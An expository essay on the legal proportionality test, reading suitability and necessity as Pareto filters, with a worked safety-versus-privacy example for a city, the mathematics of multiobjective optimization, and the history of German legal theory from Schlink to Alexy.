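# Suitability and necessity as Pareto filters: removing needless sacrifices before weighing values

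## The proportionality test and dominated options

Courts use the proportionality test to review measures that limit rights. Rights such as privacy, free expression and the freedom to choose an occupation are seldom absolute, and the state may tap a telephone or forbid a product if it can justify doing so. Judges examine the justification in a fixed order. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it promotes that aim at least to some degree (suitability), whether a milder means would serve the aim equally well (necessity), and finally whether the gain to the aim justifies the harm to the right (balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense).

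The test comes from German law. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces its spread across Europe and to Canada, South Africa, New Zealand, Israel, the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization. Stone Sweet and Mathews say that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main parts, with the United States as a partial exception. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court still applied the same four-part test in 2024, when it reviewed a law that let investigators use long-term observation and undercover agents.

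Balancing requires a judge to say how much of one value is worth how much of another. Suitability and necessity seem to let a judge reject a measure without making that comparison, either because the measure harms a right and achieves nothing or because a gentler measure would achieve just as much. Two German legal theorists, Bernhard Schlink and Robert Alexy, connected this to Pareto-optimality, a familiar idea in economics. A situation is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another.

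### The questions in order

A court applies the test only after someone has shown that a government measure limits a right. If the measure fails any one of the questions, it is unlawful, and the court need not go on to the next. In a German case, for example, food regulations banned the sale of sweets, including Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, that looked like chocolate but were mainly puffed rice. The ban limited the manufacturers' freedom of occupation.

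Its aim was to keep shoppers from buying puffed rice thinking it was chocolate, and the court accepted that aim as legitimate. Courts differ in what they require of an aim. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, contrasts the German court, which requires only a legitimate purpose, with the Canadian Supreme Court, which requires a purpose important enough to warrant overriding a constitutional right.

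The ban was also suitable, because nobody can mistake a sweet for chocolate if no shop sells it. A measure has to help only a little to pass this test, and Alexy notes in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) that laws rarely fail it. One law that did fail required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam. The German court could not see how skill with a gun would promote the proper practice of falconry.

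The ban on sweets failed the necessity test because, the court held, a label on the packet would protect shoppers just as effectively and burden the manufacturers far less. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, quotes an Israeli judgment in which the legislator starts on the lowest step of a staircase and climbs only until the measure achieves its purpose. Under the usual definition of necessity, a milder measure counts against the chosen one only if it is equally effective, so a label that half the shoppers overlooked would not have counted against the ban. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about a businessman whose assets the government froze after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK Supreme Court asks whether a less intrusive measure was open to the government "without compromising the achievement of that aim".

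If labels had been useless, perhaps because children pick out Easter rabbits without reading anything, the ban would have passed the necessity test. The court would then have had to decide whether sparing some families a disappointment justified closing down a trade. Alexy's rule for this stage is that the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. There is no agreed unit for this comparison. The UK Supreme Court describes the rights of the individual and the interests of the community as "incommensurate values", but still expects judges to strike a fair balance between them.

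### Dominance, the frontier and weights

An option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013), calls this relation Pareto superiority and illustrates it with copyright. A legislature is considering extending the term from seventy to ninety years after an author's death. If both terms give authors the same incentive to write, and the shorter one does more for the spread of knowledge, then keeping the seventy-year term dominates extending it. The legislature can conclude this from how the two terms rank on each value, without estimating how much knowledge the longer term would restrict or what that knowledge is worth.

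The *Pareto frontier* is the set of available options that no other available option dominates. It depends on which options are available, so a new invention can push an old option off the frontier even if the old option hasn't changed. If two options on the frontier differ in any of their scores, each is better than the other on at least one value, so dominance gives no reason to prefer either.

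To go further, a decision-maker can use *weights*, numbers stating how much each value counts when scores on several values are combined into one. With two values, safety and privacy, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on safety, the total is

*w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × privacy.

A sum of this kind assumes that each value contributes separately. Sartor adopts this assumption for simplicity but admits that it is questionable, since people may get more out of free speech when they are not starving. If the assumption holds, a dominated option has a lower total than the option that dominates it, whatever positive weights anyone chooses. This is because the dominating option scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one, and positive weights cannot reverse any of these differences.

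An option that no alternative dominates is not necessarily the best one. Piggins and Salles (2007) borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which one person is better off in state X and another is better off in state Y. Neither state dominates, yet a planner may still have good grounds for ranking them, for instance if the first person would gain a great deal from X and the second would lose almost nothing. An option that scores higher than every other option on one value cannot be dominated, however badly it scores on the rest. The best option, meanwhile, need not score highest on any value. Sartor suggests that keeping suspects' DNA data for a short time, with safeguards, may be preferable overall both to storing none, which is better for privacy, and to storing it indefinitely, which is better for security.

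On the Pareto reading of the proportionality test, suitability and necessity remove dominated options and leave real tradeoffs to balancing. An unsuitable measure harms a right without advancing its aim, so the option of taking no measure dominates it. An unnecessary measure harms the right more than some equally effective alternative would, so that alternative dominates it. In both cases the state could protect the right better without setting back the aim. Alexy, who derives this reading from a wider theory of rights as principles, describes the work of the two tests as "avoiding avoidable costs". When any further gain for one side is a loss for the other, someone has to decide at the balancing stage whether the gain justifies the loss.

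### Eight options for a city

Suppose a city council wants to reduce street robbery. It has eight options, including doing nothing, and scores each from 0 to 10 on safety and on privacy, where higher is better. A safety score of 0 means robbery stays at its present level, and a privacy score of 10 means the city does not intrude on anyone.

| Option | What the city does | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
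| N | No measure (the status quo) | 0 | 10 |
| A | Cameras that do not record | 0 | 8 |
| B | Cameras, recordings kept a year | 6 | 4 |
| C | Cameras, recordings kept a week | 6 | 7 |
| D | Cameras with face recognition | 7 | 2 |
| E | Better lighting and patrols | 5 | 9 |
| F | Cameras at a few sites only | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| G | Better lighting alone | 4 | 9 |

The scores are invented and are not evidence about cameras or street lamps, but the choices are ordinary. In its guide *Video devices & data protection* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, tells organisations that use cameras to check whether they could reach their goal less intrusively. It says that storing footage for a few days is often enough, because people generally notice damage within a day or two, and warns that face recognition needs a higher standard of justification.

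Option A fails suitability. The cameras do not improve safety, which stays at 0, and they lower privacy from 10 to 8 because they still point at people in the street. N is as good as A on safety and better on privacy, so N dominates A.

Pirker (2013), in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, doubts that suitability is a Pareto test, because a judge who applies it looks only at the gain to the aim and ignores the loss on the other side. This matters little for a measure like A. The loss of privacy is already before the court, since there would be no case without it, and the status quo dominates any measure that reduces privacy without improving safety. Pirker's point is stronger for measures that pass, because a finding of suitability establishes that safety rises by some amount but not how much privacy is lost. Face recognition, for example, passes even though it reduces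 privacy by eight points.

Option B passes suitability because it raises safety from 0 to 6, but it fails necessity. Option C keeps the recordings for a week instead of a year, which gives the same 6 on safety and raises privacy from 4 to 7. C is equally effective and milder, so it dominates B. Pirker agrees that the necessity test comes closer to Pareto-optimality, since the judge holds the benefit to one value fixed and looks for a smaller loss to the other.

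The council cannot eliminate C, D, E or F in the same way. Their order from most to least safe is D (7), C (6), F (5.5), E (5). Their order on privacy is the reverse, with E (9) first, then F (7.5), C (7) and D (2). Switching from any of the four to another therefore improves one value at the expense of the other. No other option in the table matches any of the four on both values, so all four pass suitability and necessity, and the council must trade safety against privacy to choose among them.

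Face recognition has the highest safety score in the table, so no alternative is equally effective and the necessity test cannot rule it out. Pirker notes that the more fully a government insists on achieving its aim, the fewer alternatives remain, until at the maximum there are virtually none. But if the council weights safety and privacy at one half each, face recognition (D) totals 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, while leaving things as they are (N) totals 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. On those weights the city would do better to choose N, even though no option in the table dominates face recognition.

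Sartor distinguishes two versions of balancing, and this comparison with the status quo is the more lenient. Under the stricter version, a measure also fails if some option that intrudes less on the right has a higher total. Sartor would limit the use of the stricter version, because a reviewer could otherwise imagine alternatives that the legislature never considered, speculate about their effects and strike down the law for falling short of them.

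Even the lenient verdict on D depends on the weights. D and N score the same when 7*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 10(1 − *w*), so *w* = 8/15, or about 0.53. A council that put 0.55 of the weight on safety and 0.45 on privacy would rank face recognition above doing nothing, but it would still rank A below N and B below C.

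## 1951 to 1983: finding the Pareto frontier before choosing weights

Analysts often have to advise people who have not agreed on how to weight their values and so cannot rank their options by arithmetic. Between 1951 and 1983, mathematicians and engineers developed ways to look for the best options on several values at once without first merging the values into a single number. Their field is now called multiobjective optimization.

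*Nonlinear Programming*, a paper by Kuhn and Tucker, contains an early statement of the problem. Albert Tucker presented the paper in Berkeley in 1950, and it appeared in print in 1951. Most of it is about maximizing one quantity under constraints, as when a factory wants the largest output from limited raw materials. A later section covers what Kuhn and Tucker call the vector maximum problem, in which each option has a list of scores, one for each goal. The solutions are the points on the Pareto frontier, and there are usually many.

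Kuhn and Tucker also showed that, under certain conditions, each of these solutions maximizes a weighted sum of the scores for some set of positive weights. They interpreted the weights as prices for the goods a factory makes. One can start with an efficient production plan and then find prices at which no other plan would be worth more.

Kuhn and Tucker noticed an oddity at the edge of the frontier. In their example, a decision-maker chooses a number *x* of 0 or more. The first goal scores *x* and the second scores 2*x* − *x*², which peaks at *x* = 1. Below 1, raising *x* improves both scores, so every setting there is dominated. From 1 upwards, raising *x* improves the first score but lowers the second, so every setting is undominated. But moving from 1 to 1.01 gains 0.01 on the first goal and loses only 0.0001 on the second, and with smaller steps the gain is even larger relative to the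 loss. Kuhn and Tucker thought most people would accept such a trade, and they excluded *x* = 1 from the solutions they called "proper".

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, found that Kuhn and Tucker's definition let similar cases through. If moving from 0 to *x* gains *x*² on one goal and loses *x*³ on another, the gain is 1/*x* times the loss, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks. Yet their definition counts 0 as proper. Under Geoffrion's definition, an undominated option is properly efficient if there is some number *M* such that, whenever another option does better on one value, the gain is at most *M* times the loss on at least one other value. Any undominated option on a finite list meets this condition, because a finite set of ratios has a largest member. The anomaly arises only when a decision-maker can vary something continuously,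 such as a tax rate.

Geoffrion wrote the memorandum at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force, and a journal published a version in 1968. He explained that most of the Air Force's system design problems involved more than one criterion, and that analysts often dealt with this by rewriting the problem with only one. Geoffrion preferred to "preserve the conflicts inherent in noncomparable criteria", so that human judgment could be used alongside the mathematics.

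### Positive weights never select a dominated option

The weighting method selects the option with the highest weighted total, however many values there are. In the survey *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, Miettinen (1994) traces the method to work by Saul Gass and Thomas Saaty in 1955 and Lotfi Zadeh in 1963.

If every weight is positive, no option dominates the one with the highest weighted total, because an option that dominated it would have a higher total.

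The proof requires every weight to be positive. Suppose the council has ruled out face recognition and puts all its weight on safety. Options B and C, which differ only in how long the city keeps its recordings, then tie for first place with 6 points each. C dominates B because it scores higher on privacy, but privacy has zero weight and doesn't affect the total. Miettinen proves that an option that wins without a tie is undominated even if some weights are zero.

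Geoffrion proved the stronger result that positive weights always select a properly efficient option, and the proof gives a number for *M*. With two values, *M* is the larger weight divided by the smaller. When the council weights safety and privacy equally, *M* is 1, and the winner is option E (better lighting and patrols) with a total of 7. Any switch away from E must therefore lose at least as much on one value as it gains on the other. Moving to C gains 1 point of safety and loses 2 of privacy, and moving to N, the status quo, gains 1 point of privacy and loses 5 of safety.

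### An undominated option that no weights select

It would be convenient if the theorem also worked in reverse. The council could then try every possible weight, collect the winners and have the whole frontier. In the table of eight options this fails. Three of the eight are dominated (A by N, B by C, and G by E), and the five that remain have these totals, where *w* is the weight on safety:

| Option | Total | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 0.9 | Wins when |
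|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 − 10*w* | **9.0** | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | *w* is below 1/6 |
| E | 9 − 4*w* | 8.6 | **7.0** | 6.0 | 5.4 | *w* is between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| F | 7.5 − 2*w* | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | never |
| C | 7 − *w* | 6.9 | 6.5 | **6.25** | 6.1 | *w* is between 2/3 and 5/6 |
| D | 2 + 5*w* | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.75 | **6.5** | *w* is above 5/6 |

The boundaries are the weights at which neighbouring winners tie. For instance, N and E tie when 10 − 10*w* = 9 − 4*w*, so *w* = 1/6.

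Option F, cameras at a few sites only, never scores highest. It beats E only when *w* is above 0.75 and beats C only when *w* is below 0.5, so at least one of them beats it at every weight. It comes closest at *w* = 2/3, where it scores about 6.17 and E and C tie at about 6.33.

A graph with safety on one axis and privacy on the other shows why. The midpoint of the line from E to C scores 5.5 on safety and 8 on privacy. Its total is the average of E's and C's totals, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. F has the same safety as this midpoint and half a point less privacy. If privacy has any weight, F therefore scores below the midpoint, and so below at least one of E and C. F lies in a dent in the frontier, which Miettinen calls a "hollow".

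If the city could put E in half its districts and C in the other half, and the scores averaged out, it could choose the midpoint, which would dominate F. The converse of the theorem holds for *convex* problems, where mixtures like this are always available. In a convex problem, any blend of two permitted options is also permitted, and it scores at least as well on each value as the same blend of their scores. Miettinen shows that for each undominated option in a convex problem, there is a set of weights, possibly including zeros, that selects it. Geoffrion shows that if the option is properly efficient, the weights can all be strictly positive. Kuhn and Tucker's example is convex, and the best setting for weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ is *x* = 1 + *v*₁/(2*v*₂). Positive weights can select any setting above 1, but selecting 1 itself requires giving the first goal no weight.

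A council with a short list of ready-made policies has no such guarantee, and F may be the policy it wants. If residents will not tolerate a safety score below 5.5 or a privacy score below 7.5, F is the only acceptable option in the table, but no choice of weights can express that preference.

### A floor instead of a weight

In systems engineering, Yacov Haimes, Leon Lasdon and David Wismer proposed another way of reducing the problem to one quantity in *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). In what became known as the epsilon-constraint method, the analyst picks one value to maximize and sets a minimum acceptable score, or floor (the epsilon), for each of the others. The analyst then traces out the frontier by moving the floors and solving the problem again.

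If the council maximizes privacy and requires at least 5.5 on safety, four options qualify. B scores 4 on privacy, C 7, D 2 and F 7.5, so the method selects F. If the safety minimum rises to 6, F no longer qualifies and the method selects C. If it rises to 7, only D qualifies. No option meets a minimum of 8, so the council would have to lower it to get an answer.

The method can reach every undominated option, whether or not the problem is convex. For any undominated option, we can set the floors at its own scores on all values but one. No option that meets those floors can then score higher on the remaining value, because it would dominate the original option.

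The necessity test has the same form. A judge reviewing option B sets the minimum safety score at 6, B's own score, then looks for an option with more privacy and finds C.

Ties cause trouble here too. With a floor of 4 on safety, E and G both qualify and both score 9 on privacy, so the method may return G even though E is safer and equally private. Miettinen proves that an option is undominated if and only if it passes the check for every value in turn, with the floors set at its own scores on the other values. G passes when the council holds safety at 4 and looks for more privacy. It fails when the council holds privacy at 9 and looks for more safety, because E offers 5. GAMS's *The eps-Constraint Method*, a version for a widely used optimization package, deals with ties partly by optimizing the values one after another when it works out the range of scores each value can take. It then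 uses those ranges to place the floors.

Floors also let the decision-maker see how much of one value must be given up to gain more of another. Vira Chankong and Haimes developed this point in a 1983 textbook. As Miettinen explains, when the scores vary smoothly and some technical conditions hold, the calculation yields a number for each floor that equals the rate at which one value must be traded for the other. In Kuhn and Tucker's example, requiring at least 0.75 on the second goal gives *x* = 1.5 as the best setting for the first. Lowering the floor by 0.01 lets *x* rise by almost exactly 0.01, so the two goals trade about one for one near that point. Equal weights would have selected the same setting, but with floors the decision-maker can learn the rate from the frontier and then decide whether to accept the trade.

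### Who speaks first, the analyst or the decision-maker

By the late 1970s there were so many methods that researchers began to sort them. In 1979 Ching-Lai Hwang and Abu Masud classified them by when the decision-maker states preferences, and Miettinen follows their classification. It has one class for methods that use no preferences and three for methods that do.

In *a priori* methods the weights come first. The council announces that safety counts for 0.6 and privacy for 0.4, the analyst computes the totals, and E wins. This is quick, but the council has to state its weights before it knows what is achievable, and they may not have the effect it intended. Suppose the analyst rescales safety to run from 0 to 100 and leaves privacy on a scale of 0 to 10. With equal weights, the winner changes from E to face recognition, because any difference in safety now adds ten times as much to the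 total. Miettinen therefore recommends bringing the scores to a similar size before weighting them, and cites a warning by the systems analyst Andrzej Wierzbicki that average users find weights hard to interpret. Stretching a scale does not affect dominance, which depends only on which option scores higher on each value.

In *a posteriori* methods, the analyst first finds the undominated options, or a good sample of them, and the decision-maker then chooses among them. The council would see N, E, F, C and D with their scores and would never need to assign a weight to privacy. It would see that moving from E to C gains one point of safety and loses two of privacy, and that moving from C to D gains one more point of safety and loses another five of privacy. The drawbacks Miettinen lists are practical. The frontier can take a lot of computing to find, and people struggle to choose from a long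 list of options or to understand a display of them.

Interactive methods alternate between the two, and they take up the largest part of Miettinen's survey. The analyst might start by showing the council option E. The council replies that it wants more safety and could accept a privacy score of 7, so the analyst sets that floor and returns with C. After seeing C, the council decides that 7.5 is the lowest privacy score it can defend to residents, so the analyst raises the floor and returns with F. The council has worked out its preferences while exploring only a small part of the frontier.

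Methods often fit more than one of these classes. The weighting method is a priori if the council supplies the weights, a posteriori if the analyst tries many weights to map the frontier, and interactive if the council adjusts its weights after each result.

Decision analysts, who advise on particular choices, also separated clearing away bad options from judging tradeoffs. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) circulated the manuscript of a textbook, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, at an international research institute in Austria, where they hoped project teams would try its methods. The book appeared the following year. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of the later edition, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) allow that dominance may eliminate some alternatives but expect that it will seldom settle the choice. The decision-maker must then judge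 how much of one objective to give up for a fixed improvement in another. Much of the work their book is known for helps people make that judgment consistently.

### Filtering when the weights are already known

If the council already has positive weights, it gains nothing by filtering first, because the option with the highest total is undominated and the filter would keep it. Filtering may even waste effort, since scoring 1,000 options means calculating 1,000 totals, while a simple dominance check compares up to 499,500 pairs.

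Filtering also gives little information about how the losing options rank. With a weight of 0.9 on safety, the dominated option B totals 5.8, ahead of the undominated options F (5.7) and E (5.4). B is excluded only because C is available, and it would return to the frontier if the city's supplier could not delete recordings after a week.

The filter is useful when nobody has settled the weights. The council can drop A, B and G before deciding how important safety is relative to privacy. A rough idea of the weights may then be enough to choose among the remaining options. If the councillors can agree only that safety deserves between 0.2 and 0.6 of the weight, they can still choose E, because it wins throughout that range.

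Finding the frontier first also helps when people disagree about weights. A councillor who gives safety 0.3 of the weight prefers E, and one who gives it 0.9 prefers face recognition. They can still agree that the city should not keep recordings for a year if a week works as well.

Sometimes one party evaluates the options and another chooses the weights. Geoffrion's analysts worked for officers who would make the final choice, and developers who train an AI system on several goals may want its users to decide how to weigh those goals. A court may think that the legislature should decide how much safety is worth. In each case, the first party can remove dominated options without making the other's decision, as long as both accept the scores and the list of values.

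### The frontier grows with the number of values

The number of values on the list strongly affects how many options the filter removes. A rival cannot dominate an option that is better on even one value, and each additional value gives the option another chance to be better.

Probability theory puts numbers on this for a simple case. Suppose there are *n* options, and each has random scores that are independent of one another, with no ties. With two values, say safety and privacy, line the options up from safest to least safe. An option is undominated exactly when it has more privacy than all the options ahead of it. The first option in the line always qualifies, the second has a chance of 1/2 of having more privacy than the first, the third has a chance of 1/3 of having the most privacy so far, and so on. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

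1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

a sum known as the harmonic number, which *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* also gives for this case. For 1,000 options it comes to about 7.5.

The same argument handles more values. Write *U*(*n*, *d*) for the expected number of undominated options among *n* when there are *d* values. Line the options up by their score on one value, best first. The option in position *k* is undominated if none of the *k* − 1 options ahead of it dominates it on the other *d* − 1 values, and the chance of that is *U*(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k*. Adding up the chances gives

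*U*(*n*, *d*) = *U*(1, *d* − 1)/1 + *U*(2, *d* − 1)/2 + … + *U*(*n*, *d* − 1)/*n*,

starting from *U*(*n*, 1) = 1, since on a single value only the top option survives. Two options and three values provide a quick check. The formula gives 1 + 1.5/2 = 1.75. Counted directly, the chance that one particular option beats the other on all three values is 1/8, so the chance that either dominates is 1/4, and the expected number left is 2 − 1/4 = 1.75.

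Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give a shorter approximation, (log *n*)^(*d* − 1)/(*d* − 1)!, where log is the natural logarithm and the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to *d* − 1. It describes the growth correctly for very large *n* but falls well short at 1,000:

| Number of values | Undominated out of 1,000 (exact formula) | Approximation |
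|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 29 | 24 |
| 4 | 76 | 55 |
| 5 | 157 | 95 |

With two values, the filter removes more than 99 percent of the options. With five values, it still removes about 84 percent, but someone must weigh the remaining 157 options against each other.

As the number of values grows, the filter eventually stops removing options. One random option beats another on all *d* values with probability 1/2^*d*, and 1,000 options form 999,000 ordered pairs. With 20 values, the expected number of pairs in which the first option dominates the second is 999,000/2²⁰, or about 0.95. With 30 values, it is below 0.001. Ilienko and Jin prove that the transition occurs when the number of values is around 2.885 times the natural log of the number of options, which is about 20 for 1,000 options. Well above that threshold, almost certainly no option dominates any other.

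Real scores are seldom independent. The formula predicts that 2.7 of eight random options will be undominated on two values, but the council's table has five because the measures that do most for safety tend to do least for privacy. Values that rise and fall together tend to leave fewer options undominated. If the council added a score for residents' peace of mind that ranked the options in the same order as safety, the frontier would not change.

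When values conflict strongly, the filter may remove no options, even if there are only two values. *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) notes that the frontier can be exponentially large in the worst case, and discusses the problem of packing a knapsack for high value and low weight. If items weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 kilograms and so on, and each is worth as many euros as it weighs in kilograms, then no two selections weigh the same, and the heavier of any two is worth more. Ten such items can be packed in 1,024 ways, none of which is dominated.

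## 1958 to 2014: how German theorists came to read the two tests as Pareto-optimality

German courts were looking for the mildest effective measure long before anyone compared this to Pareto-optimality. Schlink (2012), in *Proportionality in Constitutional Law*, traces the practice to police law. A Prussian code of 1794 gave the police the task of doing whatever was necessary to fight dangers to public safety and order, with hardly any limits. In the last decades of the nineteenth century, Prussia's High Administrative Court limited police powers by requiring police measures to pass the tests of suitability, necessity and balancing.

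After the war the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) began to hold the legislature to similar standards. An early example is the Pharmacy judgment, BVerfG (1958). The law at issue allowed a new pharmacy to open only if the public needed it to supply medicines. The authorities also had to be satisfied that the pharmacy could support itself and would not do too much damage to the business of neighbouring pharmacies.

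The German constitution protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation, but it also lets the legislature regulate occupations. The judges sorted such regulations into three levels:

| What the rule controls | Example | When the legislature may use it |
|---|---|---|
| How people practise the occupation | Rules on storing medicines | When sensible considerations of the common good support it |
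| Who may enter, through conditions candidates can meet | Training and exams | To protect a paramount community interest, if the conditions are in proportion to it |
| Who may enter, through conditions beyond candidates' control | A limit on new pharmacies | Only against serious dangers to a paramount interest that are proven or highly probable |

The legislature must choose the level that interferes least with the choice of occupation. It may move up a level only if it can show, with high probability, that measures on the level below would not deal with the danger effectively. The pharmacy law was on the top level. According to Schlink, the court struck it down as unnecessary because rules on storing and selling medicines would have protected patients.

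The judges mixed this question with weighing. They also called for "careful balancing" of the opposing interests, and the levels rest on the view that choosing an occupation deserves more protection than practising it in one's own way. Earlier the same year, the court had decided the Lüth case by balancing. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, describes how Lüth called for a boycott of films by Veit Harlan, once the most prominent Nazi director, and how a Hamburg court ordered him to stop. The Constitutional Court weighed Lüth's freedom of expression against the competing considerations and decided in his favour.

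### Schlink and the move from persons to values

By the 1970s the court spoke of balancing so often that it was hard to tell what the word meant. Schlink (1976) tried to find out in *Abwägung im Verfassungsrecht* ("Balancing in Constitutional Law"). The book was his doctoral dissertation at Heidelberg, and he wrote part of it while working on a research project about mathematical methods in law. The indexes to the court's published decisions seldom listed "balancing", so he went through all the decisions up to the summer of 1974.

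Schlink often found that ambitious theories of balancing had no consequences, while a modest practice alongside them had many. For instance, the court did not distinguish between balancing interests, goods and values. In its decisions on occupational freedom after the Pharmacy judgment, he saw the court moving away from weighting and comparing goods and towards testing suitability and necessity.

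To describe that practice more exactly, Schlink turned in his sixth chapter to game theory and to welfare economics, the study of how to compare distributions of goods. He saw a similarity between the economists' problems of distribution and the courts' problems of balancing, and he discussed Pareto-optimality as a criterion for constitutional law. He also noted that economists usually start from a given set of alternatives, whereas in constitutional law someone has to search for other ways of regulating.

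Economists apply the Pareto criterion to persons. Petersen explains in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) that a measure counts as more efficient if it raises the utility of at least one person and leaves nobody worse off. Each person's own preferences determine whether that person is better off. Lawyers replace the two persons with a right and a public aim, such as occupational freedom and public health, which have no preferences. A court or legislature must therefore judge how well a measure serves each of them.

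Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement can also depend on whether we compare persons or values. Pharmacists who already owned a shop gained from the limit on new ones, so striking it down was not a Pareto improvement among persons. It was a Pareto improvement on the two values of health and occupational freedom, provided that rules on storage and sale protected patients equally well. The judges suspected that such limits served to shield existing businesses from competition. They held that this motive could never justify interfering with the choice of an occupation, so the established pharmacists' profits were not among the values compared.

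A list of values can also hide conflicts between people. If the city council in the earlier example moved its cameras from one district to another, the privacy score might stay at 7 while different people lost their privacy. Someone who thinks people in the second district have already put up with enough surveillance would not accept that the two arrangements are equally good. To express this objection, the council would have to give each district its own privacy score or add a score for fairness.

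### Should courts stop before balancing?

Petersen credits Schlink with the first proposal for a proportionality test without the balancing stage. In the introduction to his book, Schlink wrote that his model had nothing to do with weighting and comparing public and private values, and that one might doubt whether "balancing" was still the right name for it. Petersen's notes cite the book's entire last chapter for this test. In that chapter, Schlink turns his model into a doctrine of constitutional rights.

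Critics such as Schlink give two reasons for stopping there. First, it may be possible to rank options on a single value, but balancing also requires comparing values with each other, and they see no objective scale for that. Second, on Petersen's account, they regard a choice between competing values as a choice about what kind of society people want to live in. Voters can remove a legislature whose choices they dislike, but not the judges. Petersen cites a 2001 essay by Schlink for the conclusion that courts should not review the balance the legislature has struck.

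In 2012 Schlink still called balancing "unavoidably subjective" and said that suitability and necessity could be determined objectively, "at least, ideally". But he now gave arguments both for leaving the balancing to the legislature and for giving it to judges, and did not choose between them. The arguments for judges were that they can work more calmly and are at least indirectly legitimate.

The word "ideally" matters because the facts are often uncertain. Schlink imagines a law that makes carmakers fit expensive exhaust filters to protect the climate, when nobody is sure the filters help. The law falls if the legislature must prove that they help, but stands if the carmakers must prove that they don't. Schlink knows of no country that always follows either rule. Some courts demand strong proof when the freedom is central to a person's autonomy and the aim is minor, and accept much weaker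 proof when the reverse is true. The Pharmacy judgment had such a rule for its top level. A judge who sets the standard of proof this way is already considering how important the freedom and the aim are, even if the question is only whether a measure works.

Schlink also gives an example of what the first two tests allow. A lame man sits on his porch while a child picks apples from his tree. He shouts, and the child laughs. The man has a gun within reach and no other way to drive the child off. Shooting would be suitable and necessary for protecting his property, but nearly everyone would condemn it, because a child's life is worth far more than some apples.

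The 1976 model has a safeguard against results like this. Schlink treats protecting a "minimum position" as a problem that remains after a court has tested suitability and necessity. In a chapter on legal certainty, he describes balancing as those two tests plus respect for that minimum. A minimum position works like a floor in the epsilon-constraint method, except that it protects the right instead of the aim. Suppose the lowest privacy score the constitution allows is 3. Suitability and necessity remove A and B as before, and the floor removes D (face recognition), which scores 2. The council may then choose freely among N, C, E, F and G.

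Balancing can draw distinctions that a fixed minimum of protection cannot. In 1963 the Constitutional Court considered whether the state could extract a defendant's spinal fluid to find out whether he was mentally competent. Schlink reports that the judges accepted the aim as legitimate and the procedure as helpful and necessary. But it was also painful and dangerous, and they allowed it only in cases of serious crime. A fixed minimum of bodily integrity would either permit the procedure for every offence or forbid it for every offence. To permit it only for serious ones, a court has to compare the harm with the importance of the aim.

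Petersen objects to leaving all such comparisons to the legislature for a different reason. Legislatures tend to neglect minorities, and well-organised lobbies can win more consideration than their numbers justify. If courts exist to protect people whom the political process serves badly, they can give up balancing only if they have an equally effective way of controlling that process. This objection does not apply to suitability and necessity, which both Schlink and his opponents would keep.

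### Alexy's derivation

Alexy reached the same view of the two tests through a different argument, and he kept the balancing stage. He set out his theory in a German book in 1985 and restated it in the 2003 article and in 2014. It starts by distinguishing two kinds of legal norm. A *rule* requires something definite, and people either comply or don't. One of Alexy's examples is the sentence in the German constitution that abolishes the death penalty. A *principle* requires people to realize something as far as is factually and legally possible, so they can satisfy it to a greater or lesser degree. Alexy calls principles "optimization requirements" and argues that constitutional rights have this character.

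Suitability and necessity deal with the limits of what is factually possible, which depends on the available measures and their effects. Balancing deals with the limits of what is legally possible, which depends mainly on competing principles.

Alexy illustrates suitability with a measure *M* that the state adopts to promote principle P1. *M* does nothing for P1 and sets back another principle, P2. Dropping *M* would therefore realize P2 to a higher degree without setting back P1, so the two principles taken together forbid *M*.

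The exam for falconers, which the court rejected in November 1980, fits this pattern. P1 is the proper practice of falconry, and P2 is the general freedom to act as one likes. The law made falconers take the same exam as applicants for a general hunting licence. This burdened P2 and, in the judges' view, did not promote P1. They could reach that view by comparing the exam with no exam, without working out what a good test for falconers would contain.

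Necessity concerns two measures that promote P1 equally well, one of which interferes less with P2. Choosing the milder measure serves P2 better without serving P1 any less. In the puffed-rice case, decided in January 1980, P1 is consumer protection and P2 is the manufacturers' freedom of occupation. If labels protect shoppers as well as the ban did, which is open to dispute, the two principles together require labels instead of the ban.

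Alexy says that the two measures need only be equally suitable "broadly speaking". The Pareto argument requires the milder measure to be at least as suitable as the other. If labels protect shoppers even slightly less well than a ban, they serve P1 less well and so do not dominate the ban.

Once no such improvement is left, only legal limits remain. Each principle must still be realized as far as possible, but what is legally possible now depends on the other principle, and balancing determines how far each must give way.

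The first half of this derivation requires much less than the whole theory of principles. Anyone who thinks that both values count for something, and that nothing else is at stake, has a reason to replace a dominated measure with the one that dominates it. This argument does not rely on the concept of optimization requirements, and Schlink could accept it in 1976 even though he rejected balancing. Alexy makes the more ambitious claim that the three-part test and the nature of principles each follow from the other. That claim depends on the balancing stage, which is the subject of most of the controversy about his theory.

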